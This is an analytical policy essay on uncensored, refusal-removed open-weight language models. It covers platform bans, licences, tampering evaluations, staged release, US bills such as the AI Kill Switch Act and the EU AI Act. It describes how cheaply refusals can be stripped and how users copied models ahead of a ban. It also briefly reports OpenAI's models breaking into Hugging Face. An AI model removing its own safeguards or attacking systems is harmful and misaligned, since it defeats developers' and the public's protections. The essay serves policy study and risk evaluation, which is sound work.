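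A 2025 case shows how well people can move models when a platform bans them. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in May that it would ban models of real people, and gave uploaders a short time before removing them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Advance notice is fair to uploaders, but it also gave these users time to copy the models. Language models are usually larger files, so saving thousands of them would cost more, though people would only need to save the best.

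None of these measures would stop a determined criminal, who can remove safeguards without help. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that this is still different from giving everyone unrestricted access to models with their safeguards removed. He seems right, since an extra half-hour of work means little to an organised group but may deter someone acting on impulse.

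### What developers can do before and after release

Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers the center had studied in 2023 published conditions on how people may use their models. Only three disclosed how they enforced these conditions, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

A licence can still support a takedown. Hugging Face lets developers report uploads that infringe their intellectual property. If the uploader files a valid objection, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action. In 2023, Meta got leaked copies of the first Llama taken down. Developers give up most of this power when they choose a permissive licence. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which lets people modify and redistribute the model freely. Many paid services have ignored bans on commercial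 use, which suggests that licences do little to deter people who are anonymous or don't expect a lawsuit.

Developers have more influence before release, when they can test what an attacker could do with the model. Casper and colleagues call such tests model tampering evaluations and consider them necessary for judging real-world risk. The developer removes the refusals from its own model, as an attacker would, and may also train it in a dangerous subject, then measures how useful the result is. In terms of the previous section's equation, the developer assumes that the altered model answers every request and measures the share of answers that are correct.

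Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. Such a test is less reliable if the developer's own attack is weak, and the developer has to guess what outsiders will manage with methods that don't exist yet. A wrong guess can't be corrected after release because nobody can recall the weights.

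Staged release is meant to reduce the risk of such a mistake. The developer first offers partial access, for instance through a hosted service, and watches for unexpected uses. It can then strengthen the safeguards or decide not to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues list this among their main areas for research. But customers who can't alter a hosted model won't reveal what an altered version would do. Giving the weights only to selected people risks a leak, as happened with Meta's first Llama within a week.

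According to WYSU's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says hosting platforms can limit access to models specifically trained for "harmful purposes", and developers should evaluate a model's potential for harm before releasing it. The report also discusses filtering dangerous material out of training data. Like Hugging Face's policy, the advice for platforms can miss general-purpose models with their refusals removed, because these need not have been trained for any particular harm. The report acknowledges that once weights are public, it can be hard to tell legitimate uses from malicious ones.

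### Congress after the April demonstration

In late April 2026, NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said in a video afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available such software was on "kind of the black market", and that people could use it to build weapons of mass destruction. The models are on well-known public websites, which makes them easier to find than he suggested but also means that Congress would be dealing with identifiable American companies.

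The best-known bill since then, the AI Kill Switch Act, had a different cause. Members of both parties in the House proposed it in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, reports that the bill would require leading AI companies to build a way to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, adds that the government could also restrict risky models. Such a switch works on a company's own computers but could not shut down a copy of a model on someone's laptop, and anyone able to edit the weights could probably disable a switch that came with them.

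In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block could matter a good deal for open-weight models if the government used it before release, because blocking achieves little afterwards. It would not help with models already in circulation or those that foreign developers publish abroad. A duty of care might reach a company that sells access to uncensored models, but it would be unlikely to reach a hobbyist known only by a username.

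Policymakers in Washington were also debating whether to ban open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2*. Hugging Face had relied on an open-weight model to investigate the attack against it, which complicated the case for a ban.

### Europe's rules for people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Someone who modifies another developer's model can become a provider too, with duties limited to the modification. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this applies, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

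For gpt-oss-120b, the threshold for counting as a provider would be about 700,000 chip-hours, whereas Heretic can finish in minutes. Hardly anyone who makes an uncensored model will therefore count as a provider. Abliteration changes a model's behaviour a great deal with very little computing, so the amount of computing is a poor measure of behavioural change, though it is a sensible measure of whether someone has built a substantially new model.

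The Act instead puts most of the burden on the original developer. It exempts open-source models from some duties, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models have to consider serious misuse even if they give the weights away, which is another reason to test a model with its refusals removed.

Other European rules apply to content that is illegal in itself. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that, after the AI Forensics investigation, Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content. Sexual images of children are illegal whoever makes them, but text models that seldom refuse requests are generally legal, so regulators have much less basis for acting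 against those models.

### Objections to restricting uncensored models

Restrictions could hamper safety research. Ma and colleagues, for example, relied on a public abliterated model in their work on protecting refusals when models are merged. Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn" about whether platforms should host abliterated models.

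A platform could keep altered models available to approved researchers, but it would have to decide who qualifies. Requiring a university address, for example, would have excluded Simon Lermen, who had no affiliation. Losing access would most affect researchers who lack the equipment or expertise to make their own altered copies.

The free-expression objection concerns what adults may ask a program on their own computers. Weidmann, who calls safety training "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that removing it turns a model into "an answering machine". The objection is a stronger argument against punishing people who use such a model than against a website that declines to host one, because the website's owner has interests too and users can go elsewhere. This distinction is less convincing when one site dominates. Huang puts Hugging Face's users at more than 18 million, and few people would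 see a model it refused to list. The objection would be most serious if a government could block models, since publishers would then have nowhere else to go within the country.

Weidmann also argues that restrictions would leave unrestricted AI to the powerful. Casper and colleagues take the risks of open weights seriously but count the decentralisation of power among the benefits. Huang makes a similar case for open weights in general, though Nvidia profits from them. But an open-weight model can still refuse requests. A small company can download an ordinary Qwen model, run it privately, adapt it and keep it if Alibaba changes its terms, all without removing its refusals. Concern about concentrated power is therefore a strong argument against banning open-weight models, but a much weaker one against a platform's decision to host the originals and not uncensored derivatives.
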